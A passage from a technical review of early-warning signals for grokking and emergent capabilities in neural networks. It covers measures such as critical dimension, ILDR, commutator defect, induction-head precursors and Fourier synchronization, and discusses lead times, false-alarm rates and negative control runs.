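- *Kernel alignment* measures how much more alike representations are when they share a label. It indicates how quickly a new readout would begin to learn from them. Higher alignment on training inputs than on test inputs means that updates to the readout favor the training examples.

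The experiments measured critical dimension and kernel alignment in transformers and simpler networks trained on modular addition, permutation composition and sparse parity. Depending on the task and network, 20 to 80% of the total fall in critical dimension on training inputs, and 5 to 50% on test inputs, came before test accuracy began to rise. If training had switched strictly from lazy to rich, the share should have been close to zero. The difference in kernel alignment was typically largest after training accuracy became perfect and before test accuracy began to rise, then shrank. It was much smaller in control runs without this delay.

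Chou and colleagues conclude that the encoder improves slowly throughout training, while the readout adapts quickly to the training examples. This contradicts the idea of an abrupt switch, but not the finding that scaling the output changes the delay. They produced most of their control runs by scaling down the output.

The results are only moderately encouraging for monitoring. At the low end of the range, just 5% of the improvement on test inputs came early. The controls were networks that generalized promptly, so they do not show whether critical dimension falls in networks that never generalize.

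Chou and colleagues attribute some published cases of delayed generalization to the training recipe. In *Omnigrok*, for example, the delay on handwritten digits required unusually large initial weights and training on only 1,000 of the 60,000 images. When they reproduced this result, linear probe accuracy fell and critical dimension rose during the plateau, so the representation was getting worse. Test accuracy eventually reached only about 80%. With ordinary initial weights and 10,000 images, both the delay and the deterioration disappeared.

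They reach a similar conclusion about epoch-wise double descent, in which test performance improves, worsens and improves again. Their example was an image classifier trained with 10% or 20% of its labels deliberately wrong, and correcting the labels removed the effect. A long delay therefore doesn't guarantee that useful structure is forming. In the digits example, a monitor designed to detect a steadily improving representation would have shown the opposite.

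### Evenly spaced embeddings

Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Progress Measures*, return to weight decay but focus on how the network embeds each number. They argue that weight decay makes the embeddings more uniform, so that neighboring numbers lie close together, and that a network can then answer a test pair by analogy with nearby training pairs. Their measure is the average distance between the embeddings φ(*i*) of successive numbers:

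MED = (1/*p*) Σ ‖φ(*i* + 1) − φ(*i*)‖

Their account requires uniformity and also training pairs that lie close enough to the test pairs. To check this, they excluded blocks of the addition table modulo 97 from training. Test accuracy peaked at 99% when the excluded square was about 30 numbers wide and at 57% when it was about 60 wide. When they excluded a strip of about 67 rows, accuracy peaked below 8% and no late jump occurred. But they trained on 30% of the remaining pairs, so the training set also shrank, from about 2,800 pairs to fewer than 900 in the last case. Some of the failure may therefore be due to a dataset below the critical size.

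The measure falls at the same time as the test loss, so it does not give an early warning. In networks with more layers, it kept falling while test accuracy swung up and down. The measure is also hard to reconcile with the circuit that Nanda and colleagues found, in which successive numbers are more than 110° apart on four of the five circles. Because successive numbers do not end up close together in such a network, a falling distance would mostly reflect shrinking embeddings.

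### What opens the gap and what closes it

Test accuracy can stay flat for two reasons while useful structure forms. In modular addition, a memorizing circuit outweighs the generalizing one. In the sparse parity experiments of Barak and colleagues, there was nothing to memorize, but a partial solution was no more accurate than guessing. For this second reason, test accuracy can lag behind the forming structure even when training and test accuracy rise together.

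Where memorization causes the delay, the parameter norm strongly affects its length. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) held the norm fixed throughout training at different multiples of the value at which their networks normally generalize. The networks still generalized, but each 10% increase in the norm roughly doubled the time they took. Layer normalization, a standard component that rescales activations, changed this effect because it makes the output depend less on the size of the weights. For ordinary training, *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) derives a delay that grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the squared norms of the memorizing and generalizing solutions. With the simplest optimizer, doubling the weight decay should halve the delay.

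The delay also depends on which examples the network represents similarly, not only on the norm. Howe (2026), in *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, added a second training objective that pulled together the representations of chosen groups of examples. All 10 ordinary runs generalized within 50,000 epochs. With examples grouped by their true sum, 22 of 30 runs did, the fastest 2.75 times sooner than the matching ordinary run. With examples grouped by *a* − *b*, which requires the same periodic features, 14 of 15 runs generalized, but typically no sooner than ordinary runs. With random groups, none of 20 runs generalized. When Howe imposed the norms from the true-sum runs on ordinary training, none of 15 runs generalized, so the norm cannot account for the benefit of grouping by true sum.

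The delay shrinks or disappears when the training set is large, when the initial features already suit the task, or when the network learns features from the start. *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena* (2025) lists several ways to induce this early feature learning, including smaller initial weights, a smaller output scale and larger target values. Holding the norm low also shortens the delay, and in Howe's experiments it made generalization a median of 8.6 times faster. These changes save computation, so developers have good reason to adopt them. But if the generalizing circuit determines the output almost as soon as it forms, even a perfect measurement of the circuit will give little warning.

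## What makes a signal a forecast: lead time, false alarms and control runs

An early warning is possible when a circuit starts forming before the network's output changes. Before relying on such a warning, an engineer would want to know how early it usually comes and how often it comes when no change follows. Plots of an internal measure rising before test accuracy don't show the false alarm rate if they include only runs that generalized.

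In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe scores signals in a way that addresses both, using the following terms:

- An *event* is the first time a run meets a fixed behavioral criterion, such as 95% test accuracy.
- An *alarm* is the moment a signal crosses its threshold. A run can have only one, and the alarm rule may use only what the run has logged so far.
- *Lead time* runs from the alarm to the event, so an alarm after the event earns none.
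- A *miss* is a run that has the event but no alarm.
- A *negative run* is one in which the event never comes, and a *false alarm* is an alarm in such a run. The false-alarm rate is the share of negative runs with an alarm.

An event has to be defined by an absolute level. Howe first defined one as half of a run's own maximum, but a stray value late in one run spoiled that definition. An engineer also could not have applied it during a run, because the maximum is unknown until training ends.

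### Thresholds, base rates and negative runs

An alarm that goes off at the first step of every run catches every event with the longest possible lead time, so only its false-alarm rate shows that it is useless. Real signals also trade missed events against false alarms, though less severely. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (Wang, Ying and Kanamori, 2026) tested a general-purpose signal on 17 small transformers, 5 of which grokked. With a low threshold, the signal caught all 5 but gave false alarms in 11 of the other 12. With a high threshold, it caught 2 and gave 3 false alarms.

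A researcher who sets the threshold after seeing the test runs can pick whichever value suits them. Howe therefore sets it on separate runs, allowing at most 5% false alarms there, and does not change it afterwards. Epilepsy research shows what can happen without such precautions. Around the turn of the century, many algorithms seemed able to predict seizures, as Kuhlmann, Lehnertz and colleagues recount in *Seizure prediction*. A 2007 review then found fundamental flaws in how researchers tested them, and stricter tests found nothing better than chance. In a later trial, doctors fitted an algorithm to each patient's earlier recordings and then ran it in real time for four months. It beat chance for all nine patients, though it did very well for only three.

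Even an alarm with good error rates can be wrong most of the time if the event is rare. Suppose that 2% of training runs undergo some harmful shift, and that an alarm catches 90% of these shifts with a false-alarm rate of 5%. In 1,000 runs, the numbers would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| No shift | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 alarms, or about 27%, are right. Catching every shift would raise this to just 29%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.5% would raise it to 79%. In an experiment where half the runs undergo the shift, the original alarm would be right 95% of the time, so a high figure from such an experiment may not hold in ordinary use.

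Negative runs also guard against selection bias. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) simulated animal populations that were stable but could, in rare cases, collapse by chance. They selected 266 that had collapsed and found that two standard warning signs, growing variability and growing similarity between successive measurements, were more common just before collapse than in the simulations as a whole. No underlying change had been pushing these populations toward collapse, so selecting them because they collapsed had made the signs look more informative than they were. Experiments that repeat the same process many times and keep every outcome avoid this problem.

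Some negative runs are more informative than others. A run may count as negative only because training stopped too soon. In the grokking experiments of Truong and colleagues, for example, a high weight norm could delay generalization past the end of training, so an alarm in such a run could well be right. Other runs fail to generalize because the network has learned the wrong structure, as in the earlier experiments where Howe trained networks to represent random groups of sums as similar. Researchers can also create negative runs by removing something the capability needs, which gives them the strongest grounds for calling an alarm false.

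### Forecasting grokking

Howe first applied this scoring to 466 grokking runs, some with transformers learning modular arithmetic and others with simple networks learning to recognize handwritten digits. Many of the runs came from earlier experiments that had changed the timing of generalization by a factor of up to about 100, for instance by holding the weight norm fixed.

Forecasting worked well when the test runs resembled the ones used to set the thresholds. On the digits task, a rule that combined several features, including the weight norm, gave a median lead time of 10,400 steps on new seeds, or 60% of the delay, and raised no false alarms in runs with the wrong structure. Howe then registered predictions for fresh runs before training them. Their median lead time was 18,000 steps, above the passing mark of 5,200 that Howe had set.

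The rule failed when Howe fitted it to ordinary runs and tested it on runs with interventions. The weight norm alone now gave a median lead time of zero. Truong and colleagues' experiments help explain why. In ordinary training on modular arithmetic, the norm rises while the network memorizes and then shrinks under weight decay, and the network generalizes when the norm reaches a very consistent value. For addition modulo 59, this value stayed between 54.8 and 56.4 as the training set grew from 30% to 65% of the table. The norm therefore indicates how close an ordinary run is to generalizing. But networks can also generalize at other norms, so an alarm set to the usual value can miss the event.

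The combined rule failed for the same reason, since the interventions disturbed the features that had kept its false alarms down. A simpler probe of what the network's representations contained still gave between 4,400 and 16,400 steps of warning, but it tended to go off in negative runs that looked like successful ones. Howe got around this by combining the probe with a range of norms in which generalization was possible, taken from the earlier experiments and not fitted to the new data. The combination gave a median lead time of 12,400 steps under the same interventions and missed no events. Thresholds fitted on one task, arithmetic or digits, did not work on the other.

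Two other attempts failed outright. On one set of arithmetic runs, no rule could keep false alarms to 5%, because some networks formed the complete structure but never generalized. These networks showed more apparent progress than successful networks did before they generalized. The other attempt used a probe that needed no labels. It gave a lead time of 34,200 steps in validation, but in a preregistered confirmation it raised false alarms on fresh runs with the wrong structure. Howe examined individual runs and found that the probe was largely detecting which networks had undergone an intervention.

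### Induction heads and their precursor

The second half of Howe's study concerns language models and a capability whose mechanism researchers understand much better than most. The capability is induction. After the sequence A B C A B, the circuit predicts C in two steps:

1. In an early layer, a *previous-token head* attends from each token to the one before it and copies that token's identity forward. The position holding C now also carries the information "preceded by B".
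2. In a later layer, an *induction head* at the final B searches for a position marked "preceded by B". It finds the C and raises the logit for C as the next token.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) gave the first full account of how induction heads develop in language models. The rule these heads follow does not depend on what the tokens mean, so researchers test for it with a sequence of random tokens repeated once. An induction head's score is its average attention from each repeated token to the token that followed its first occurrence. A previous-token head's score is its average attention to the token immediately before.

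Olsson and colleagues compared a model's predictions on the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book before and after induction heads formed. Afterwards, the model was better at completing "Dursleys", a name that appears several times. It was worse at predicting "Potter" in the first mention of Mrs Potter, because "Dursley" had twice followed "Mrs".

The induction head depends on the previous-token head's output, and a head cannot read the output of another head in its own layer, so a standard one-layer transformer does not form this circuit. When Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each position also carried information about the preceding token, one-layer models gained the in-context learning they had lacked.

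In *What Survives the Reset*, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) tested this dependence by transplanting heads. They trained a 12-layer model on English, copied parts of it into a randomly initialized model, and trained the result on 30 million more words with a new vocabulary. Copying the first layer, two previous-token heads and four induction heads gave 79% of the benefit of copying all the layers. Without the two previous-token heads, this fell to 39%, barely above the 37% from copying the first layer and six random heads.

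The time at which induction heads form depends strongly on how developers set up training. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted a formula for the number of training steps *U* from the number of sequences in a batch, *B*, and the number of tokens in a sequence, *C*:

*U* = *e*^13.26 / (*B*^0.37 · *C*^0.62)

With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the formula predicts about 2,800 steps. Measured in tokens instead of steps, the predicted and observed times had a correlation of 0.986. The formula requires no training, but it predicts the same time for every random seed.

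The random seed can considerably affect when, or even whether, a model learns a specific ability. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tested ten seeds at each of five sizes of Pythia, a family of public language models, on a simple repetition task. The models learned it at widely varying times, and a few of the smaller ones never did. The task required both a previous-token head and a copying head. Inserting the later attention patterns into the checkpoint just before a model learned the task produced most of the missing ability.

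### Forecasts for individual training runs

Howe began with public checkpoints. After 1.07 billion tokens, Pythia's previous-token score was already 0.37, while its induction score was still 0.019. By the next checkpoint examined, the induction score had risen to 0.93. The previous-token score also rose first in two generations of OLMo, another public model family. After 1 billion tokens, OLMo-2 had a previous-token head but could not copy.

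These checkpoints show the order but are too far apart for a forecast. According to Howe, public collections also have only one run per configuration. *PolyPythias* (2025) is an exception, with ten seeds at each of five sizes. However, its checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart after step 512, and induction appears in the first of those gaps.

Howe therefore trained 45 small transformers on an artificial language in which each token's probability depended on the previous token and passages sometimes repeated. Thirty of them had two layers and differed only in their random seed. The other 15 were built as negative controls. Ten were trained on text without repetition, and five had only one layer. The event to be forecast was an advantage of at least 2 nats (about seven times the probability on the right token) on repeated random sequences at two consecutive tests. The alarm went off when the previous-token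 score in the first layer reached 0.10.

Between steps 5,650 and 7,400, all 30 two-layer networks learned to copy. The table compares three signals by rank correlation, which is 1 when the order of the alarms exactly matches the order of the events.

| Signal | Rank correlation with event time | Median lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head | 0.977 | 975 steps |
| Training loss | 0.977 | 50 steps |
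| Early gradual rise in copying | −0.03 | not reported |

Howe chose the loss threshold with hindsight so that the loss rule would perform as well as possible. Even so, the rule triggered only after the change had begun, and in at least one run it was 25 steps too late. The preregistered comparison used only rank correlation, which did not separate the two signals, so Howe now reports lead time as well. The gradual improvement in copying before the main jump did not indicate when the jump would come.

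Howe turned each alarm into a forecast by measuring how much the lead time varied across 15 of the seeds. The resulting rule predicted that the event would come between 825 and 1,125 steps after the alarm, and it was right for all 15 of the other seeds. This made the predictions more precise, although the event times varied only modestly to begin with. Guessing the middle of the range of event times would have been wrong by at most 875 steps, and using the alarm reduced that maximum error to 150 steps.

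Howe then fixed the rule publicly and tested it on new configurations, scoring each test once.

| What changed | Events inside the forecast interval | Median lead time | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider network, less repetition | 10 of 10 | 1,012 steps | 0 of 3 |
| Different artificial language | 9 of 10 | 988 steps | 0 of 3 |

Neither test changed the overall pace of learning much. In a further study, halving the learning rate multiplied the gap between alarm and event by 2.27, and halving the batch size multiplied it by 2.35. A forecast of 975 steps would have been badly wrong in those runs. Looking back over 80 runs, Howe found that the alarm came at a fairly constant fraction of the time to the event, with a median of 0.843. This suggests predicting the event at about 1.19 times the alarm time. In a third blind test, at a new learning rate, all five events fell within the predicted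 range of 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm time.

That range is much less precise than the original rule. For an alarm at step 5,500, the fixed rule predicts an event between steps 6,325 and 6,625, while the proportional rule allows anything from 6,105 to 7,480. The second interval is almost as wide as the whole spread among the original 30 seeds. The ratios in the third test ran from 1.160 to 1.226, so a narrower range would have covered them, but five runs are too few to justify one. Howe has no tested explanation for why the fraction is about 0.84.

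### When a precursor forms for another reason

The first set of negative runs turned out to be an easy test. Howe had expected previous-token heads to form even in text without repetition, which would have caused false alarms. The heads did not form, because a network can predict the next token in that language from the current token alone.

Howe then designed a language in which the previous token did help with ordinary prediction, and trained ten networks on a version of it in which induction could not develop. The previous-token score crossed its threshold in all ten, at steps ranging from 650 to 4,400, giving a false alarm each time. The previous-token head was part of the induction circuit, but in this language it was also useful without induction, so its presence no longer meant that induction was on the way. *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and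 Füllsack, 2019) reports a similar problem in other sciences, where whole classes of systems always show general warning signs without ever undergoing an abrupt change. Similarly, the sign representation in networks that compose permutations appears early even in runs that never generalize.

The fix was to require both the previous-token head and the early rise in copying at the same test, a combination Howe had specified before the runs began. It gave no false alarms in the ten blocked runs. In ten runs that did learn induction, its alarms came in exactly the same order as the events, with a median lead time of 1,900 steps. The rise in copying would not have been enough alone, because it triggered too early in two of those ten runs. But it probably determined when the combined alarm went off, since the previous-token head tends to form so early in this language. That is hard to reconcile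 with the result in the simpler language, where the same kind of behavior did not help predict when the event would happen.

Across all the experiments, the combined signal gave no false alarms in 33 manufactured negative runs. If those runs were a fair sample of future ones, the actual false-alarm rate could still be almost 9% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). If shifts occurred in 2% of runs and the signal caught 90% of them, a 9% false-alarm rate would make about five out of six alarms wrong. Ruling out a rate above 0.5% would require roughly 600 negative runs without a false alarm.

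Howe limits the claim to small models and to capabilities with a known precursor. The forecasts cover one capability in two-layer networks trained on artificial languages. Nobody knows of a precursor for most capabilities that worry developers. A company training its largest model also has only one run, with no set of seeds for calibration and no blocked runs for comparison. Any change to the training recipe that alters the pace of learning also requires recalibration. Howe considers a library of blocked runs the most practical step for larger developers, who could make one by removing the training data that a capability needs. At full scale, though, each blocked run would cost about as much as training the model itself.

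## Measures that need no prior account of the mechanism

Howe's forecasts work only for capabilities with a known precursor. Several researchers have proposed measures that don't require knowing which circuit will form.

Each of these measures still assumes something about how a network changes when it starts to generalize. One assumes that inputs with the same answer will move closer together inside the network, and another that the loss landscape will become more curved. Others look for changes in how neurons share information or in the route a text takes through the network. (Two more candidates, the local learning coefficient and oscillations in the early training loss, have sections of their own.)

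### Distances between classes

Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, proposed the inter/intra-class distance ratio, which compares the distance between classes with the spread inside them. A class here is a set of inputs with the same right answer. The calculation has four steps:

1. Run held-out inputs through the network and record the representation φ(*x*) just before the final layer.
2. Average the representations in each class *c* to find its center, μ.
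3. Compute the mean squared distance between the centers of every pair of classes, and the mean squared distance from inputs to their own center.
4. Divide the first by the second:

ILDR = mean ‖μ_c − μ_c′‖² / mean ‖φ(*x*) − μ_c‖²

Suppose each representation is a single number. Two inputs of class A are at 0 and 4, and two of class B are at 1 and 5. The class centers are 2 and 3, so the squared distance between them divided by the variance within each class is 1/4. If training moves class A to 1 and 3 and class B to 5 and 7, this ratio rises to 16. The final layer can now separate the classes easily, though it may not do so yet.

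The alarm sounds when ILDR reaches 2.5 times its value at step 3,000, a threshold that Golwala chose using one seed. In the main experiment, eight small transformers learned multiplication modulo 97 and reached 95% test accuracy between steps 4,200 and 5,900. The alarm came 500 to 1,300 steps before they reached that accuracy, averaging 950. An alarm based on falling weight norm came 450 steps too late on average.

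Golwala's tests on other tasks used one run each. The lead time was 2,900 steps for division and 14,800 for permutations of five objects, but in the permutation run the weight norm also gave a warning 12,600 steps ahead. Both alarms may have responded to something other than the final circuit, such as the sign representation, which appears early on this task even in networks that never generalize. Golwala did not check for this.

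The amount of training data also made a large difference, again with one run per row:

| Share of the table used for training | Generalization | Alarm | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15,800 | 12,400 | 3,400 |
| 30% | 3,800 | 3,300 | 500 |
| 40% | 3,000 | 3,500 | −500 |
| 50% | 3,100 | 3,100 | 0 |

Golwala's explanation is that with plenty of data, the representation reorganizes at the same time as the network generalizes. But the alarm rule cannot warn before step 3,000, because it takes its baseline at that step, so the last two runs could not have produced a useful lead time anyway. Choosing a sensible baseline step requires a rough idea of when the network will generalize.

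All the networks that Golwala used to measure lead time generalized, so a false-alarm rate can't be calculated from them. The alarm also doesn't indicate how far generalization has progressed. In five runs, test accuracy 200 steps after the alarm ranged from 7.1% to 99.3%.

### Gradient steps that do not commute

ILDR needs labeled test inputs, but the commutator defect of Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, needs only training batches. If the loss landscape were a tilted plane, a training step on batch A followed by one on batch B would end at the same weights as the two steps in reverse order. On a curved surface, the first step changes the slope for the second, so the order usually matters. To measure how much it matters at a given checkpoint:

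1. Take a step on A and then a step on B, which leads to weights θ_AB.
2. Go back to the checkpoint and take the steps in the other order, which leads to θ_BA.
3. Divide the distance between the two end points by the product of the lengths of the A step and the B step, each taken from the checkpoint:

*D* = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖η*g*_A‖ · ‖η*g*_B‖)

Here η is the step size and *g* is the gradient. For example, suppose a network has one weight, currently 4. A step on A moves it halfway to 0, and a step on B moves it halfway to 10. Taking A then B gives 4 → 2 → 6, while taking B then A gives 4 → 7 → 3.5. The end points are 2.5 apart and the steps from 4 have lengths 2 and 3, so *D* is 2.5/(2 × 3), or about 0.42.

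At regular intervals, Xu repeated this with five pairs of batches and took the median. The alarm goes off when the median exceeds both 20 and ten times its starting level. Xu tried it at several learning rates on two tasks, SCAN and Dyck. SCAN requires translating commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions, and Dyck requires tracking how deeply parentheses are nested.

| Task | Runs | Generalized | Alarm came first | Lead time |
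|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN | 13 | 12 | 11 | 800 to 112,000 steps |
| Dyck | 16 | 15 | 15 | 200 to 65,000 steps |

Xu fitted a power law to the SCAN results, where *T* is the step at which the network generalizes:

lead time = 0.149 · *T*^1.18

The exponent was 1.13 for Dyck and 1.27 in Xu's earlier work on modular arithmetic. Because all three exponents are above 1, Xu concludes that slower runs get proportionally more warning. The fit is very close (*R*² = 0.990 for SCAN), but it is weak evidence for the measure because lead time is *T* minus the alarm step. The SCAN alarms all came between steps 700 and 3,000, while *T* ranged from 1,700 to 115,000, so the lead time was bound to follow *T* closely. An alarm set for step 1,000 of every run, regardless of what the network was doing, would give an exponent of 1.21 and an *R*² of 0.985 on the same 11 runs. The formula also cannot hold for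 runs above about 39,000 steps, because it predicts a lead time longer than the run itself.

An engineer also cannot use the law directly, because *T* is unknown when the alarm goes off. Two SCAN runs with the same learning rate had alarms at step 1,500, but one generalized at step 4,000 and the other at step 16,000. In three Dyck runs, the alarm came at step 200, and generalization followed at steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500.

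The lead time also depends on what counts as generalizing. The mean for those three Dyck runs is about 4,700 steps if generalizing means 98% test accuracy at three tests in a row, but 800 if it means first reaching 95%, as in another of Xu's analyses.

Xu reports no false positives in six control runs without weight decay, but this means only that none of the six generalized. Xu does not say how many alarms occurred in those runs. In the earlier arithmetic experiments, curvature grew 30- to 50-fold in networks that never generalized, well beyond the tenfold increase in the alarm rule. The false-alarm rate is therefore unknown and could be high.

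Xu also changed the defect deliberately. Pushing the weights once to increase the defect roughly halved the time to generalization on Dyck, but a similar push stopped SCAN networks from generalizing within the training budget and had no effect in modular arithmetic. The curvature may well play some part in the change, but a larger defect does not reliably mean that generalization is closer.

### Statistics over neurons and outputs

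O-information describes how a group of variables share information. If *H* is entropy, the uncertainty in bits, then for *n* variables:

Ω = (*n* − 2) · *H*(all) + Σ [*H*(*X*ᵢ) − *H*(all except *X*ᵢ)]

Three copies of one coin toss have a total entropy of 1 bit, the same as any one or two of them. This gives Ω = 1 + 3(1 − 1) = 1. A positive Ω means the variables are mostly redundant, as they are here because each repeats the others. If two variables are instead separate coin tosses and a third records whether they match, any two determine the third, but no single variable gives any information about another. Each variable has 1 bit of entropy, while any two have 2 bits, as do all three, so Ω = 2 + 3(1 − 2) = −1. A negative Ω means synergy, where information exists only in the combination of variables.

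*Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition* (2024) measures synergy and redundancy among neurons in a two-layer network learning addition modulo 97, with five seeds per setting. The method sorts neurons into groups and searches for the most synergistic and most redundant combinations of up to ten groups. An early peak in synergy is supposed to predict grokking, but the paper presents its results as preliminary and gives no lead time or false-alarm rate. A monitor could identify the peak only after synergy had begun to fall. The published curves also rescale each quantity to run from 0 to 1, which requires knowing its maximum and minimum.

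*Transfer entropy and O-information to detect grokking in tensor network multi-class classification* (2025) computes the same statistic from a model's outputs. On pictures of clothing, the outputs shifted toward redundancy during the transition to generalization, so the shift is a concurrent signal. On a second dataset, made up of hyperspectral images, the outputs stayed synergistic and the model generalized poorly.

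The signal that Wang and colleagues tested, whose many false alarms were described in the previous section, also uses outputs. They record the log-probability that a network gives to the right answer on each of 100 fixed training examples and summarize these values with 19 percentiles. Over a short window of training, they fit a linear rule that predicts each set of percentiles from the ones just before it. The signal is the residual, which measures how far the rule's predictions are from the actual percentiles. A large residual means that the outputs are changing in a way that the linear rule doesn't capture.

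The chosen rule raised an alarm when the residual stayed above ten times its baseline for two consecutive windows. On the same 17 test runs as before, it caught 4 of the 5 that grokked and gave 6 false alarms. The median lead time was 1,068 steps, but with so few runs the 95% interval is wide, from 142 to 2,426. On another set of seeds, the same rule missed every run that grokked.

Wang and colleagues also tried the method on the network's hidden activations, but it gave no alarm in any of four runs that grokked. The version that works is closer to a detailed behavioral test on training examples than to a measurement of the network's internals. Its advantage is that it is the only measure in this section with a false-alarm rate from a reasonable number of runs that never generalized.

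### Routes through a mixture of experts

*Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* proposes measures for a much larger model. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The paper represents the experts that process a text as a sequence of short lists, one per layer. Each list contains the experts with the highest average routing weights, added in descending order until their weights total 0.7.

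The distance between two texts is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text's sequence of experts into the other's. If one text uses experts 3, 1 and 5 in the first layer and another uses 3, 2 and 5, that layer adds one substitution. A second measure is how smoothly a single text's route continues from layer to layer.

The analysis used 10 checkpoints from the one public training run of OLMoE, a model with 7 billion weights. At first, nearly all texts took the same route. The routes diverged as the model memorized its training text, then converged again while the training loss on those texts stayed flat. They converged mostly in the early layers and continued to diverge in the last layer. In four domains, including mathematics and code, the correlation between benchmark accuracy and the distance between routes was between −0.93 and −0.98. The training loss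 had no consistent relationship with accuracy.

These correlations don't show that the measure gives early warning, because they include only checkpoints from after accuracy had begun its sustained rise. Any two quantities that change steadily over the same few checkpoints will correlate strongly. The method also computes the distance on memorized texts, which it identifies by comparing their loss with the loss at the final checkpoint, so a developer would need a different definition of memorization to use the measure during training. The paper gives no alarm rule, lead time or false-alarm rate. The measure's practical advantage is that the routes are available without the extra instruction fine-tuning these checkpoints needed before they could be tested on benchmarks.

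### How much a Fourier measure assumes

Some measures seem to need no knowledge of the circuit but include a good deal of it in their definition. The Frequency Synchronization Degree is a clear case. Sivasankar (2026), in *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, computes it as follows:

1. For each neuron, average its activation over all inputs that have the same answer. This gives one value per answer.
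2. List these values in order and break the list into waves. Find the neuron's strongest frequency.
3. Find the most common frequency and the share *s* of neurons that have it.
4. With *R* possible frequencies, rescale the share so that chance is 0 and full agreement is 1: (*s* − 1/*R*) / (1 − 1/*R*).

Unlike the restricted loss of Nanda and colleagues, this measure doesn't require a list of key frequencies. But there would be little reason to compute it unless one already expected neurons to use waves.

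The first version of Sivasankar's paper claimed that the measure was the earliest predictor of the circuit for modular addition and a causal precursor of grokking. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (Truong, 2026) quotes the measure's average lead time as about 1,700 steps. Sivasankar has since withdrawn both claims and no longer relies on the addition results. The significance test was faulty because shuffling the labels left the measure unchanged, and the experiment behind the causal claim had changed the weight decay rather than the synchronization.

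The revised version uses multiplication to test how much prior knowledge the measure needs. In the second step, someone has to choose the order of the answers. The obvious order for addition is 0, 1, 2 and so on, but the useful order for multiplication comes from discrete logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. For example, the powers of 3 modulo 7, starting with 3⁰, are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, their product is 3⁵, which is 5.

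Sivasankar trained 60 networks on multiplication and computed the measure from the same activations in different orders. A score that stayed at 0.5 or higher for 500 steps counted as an alarm.

| Modulus | Order of answers | Alarms that came before generalization | Mean lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | Discrete logarithm | 19 of 20 | 1,960 |
| 59 | Natural | 1 of 18 | −2,311 |
| 97 | Discrete logarithm | 17 of 19 | 1,237 |
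| 97 | Natural | 1 of 11 | −1,327 |
| 113 | Discrete logarithm | 13 of 20 | 405 |
| 113 | Natural | 0 of 18 | −2,306 |

With the natural order, the alarm would usually have come after the network had generalized, or not at all. In 59 of the 60 networks, the discrete-logarithm order reached the threshold before both the natural order and random orders. Some of this advantage comes from the fixed threshold, because even untrained networks score higher in the discrete-logarithm order. But when Sivasankar set the threshold at an equal rise above each order's untrained level, the discrete-logarithm order still reached it first in at least 16 of 20 networks for each modulus.

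So using the measure requires knowing the task's algebraic structure, though not the particular algorithm or frequencies a network will use. Sivasankar points out that a low score is ambiguous. It could mean that no structure has formed, that the answers are in the wrong order, or that the averaging has canceled the structure out.

The revised paper also reports two negative results that apply to other measures. In all 179 runs that grokked, the network memorized its training set before it generalized, and memorization gave more notice on average than synchronization did. Anything that changes during memorization will therefore have a long lead time. Synchronization also barely predicted when a particular run would generalize. Over nine tasks, its rank correlation with the generalization step was 0.18, and in eight of them the lead time varied more between seeds than the generalization step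 did.

Only one of Sivasankar's 180 runs failed to generalize, which is too few to estimate a false-alarm rate. In *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, Mehendale and Chopra (2026) had more runs that never generalized and tested a related measure of how periodic the neurons' responses are. They conclude that it cannot serve as a warning, because it rose before generalization but also rose in every network that never generalized.

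### Changes that come too late

Other plausible signals come after the event. Many researchers have observed that weight matrices become simpler around the time a network groks. One way to quantify this is effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions that a matrix uses. If *p*ᵢ is each direction's share of the matrix's total strength, then:

effective rank = exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ)

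Ten equally strong directions give 10, while two directions with shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give about 1.4.

Truong tracked the rank of the embedding matrix in networks trained on modular arithmetic, continuing long after they had generalized. In the simple networks without attention, the rank was still three to five times its final value when test accuracy rose, and it took at least 10,000 more steps to settle. At the transition, two groups of networks trained with slightly different limits on their weight norm had effective ranks of about 46 and 48. After more training, their ranks were about 42 and 12. Measuring the rank at the transition would not have distinguished the two groups.

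Mehendale and Chopra found a shorter delay in transformers. All 29 networks memorized their training data within 250 steps and generalized between steps 6,500 and 21,000, and the rank of one weight matrix fell fastest about 900 steps after generalization. The two delays are not directly comparable, since Truong timed the end of the fall and used a different matrix, but in both cases the fall came too late to be a warning. The fall also does not seem to cause generalization, since 15 of 20 networks failed to generalize when Mehendale and Chopra forced the embedding to have low rank from the start.

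The timing can depend on an ordinary design choice. When Truong added layer normalization to a transformer and changed nothing else, the share of the compression that was complete when the network generalized fell from 87% to 25%. A threshold or lead time calibrated on one architecture may therefore be wrong for another, even on the same task.

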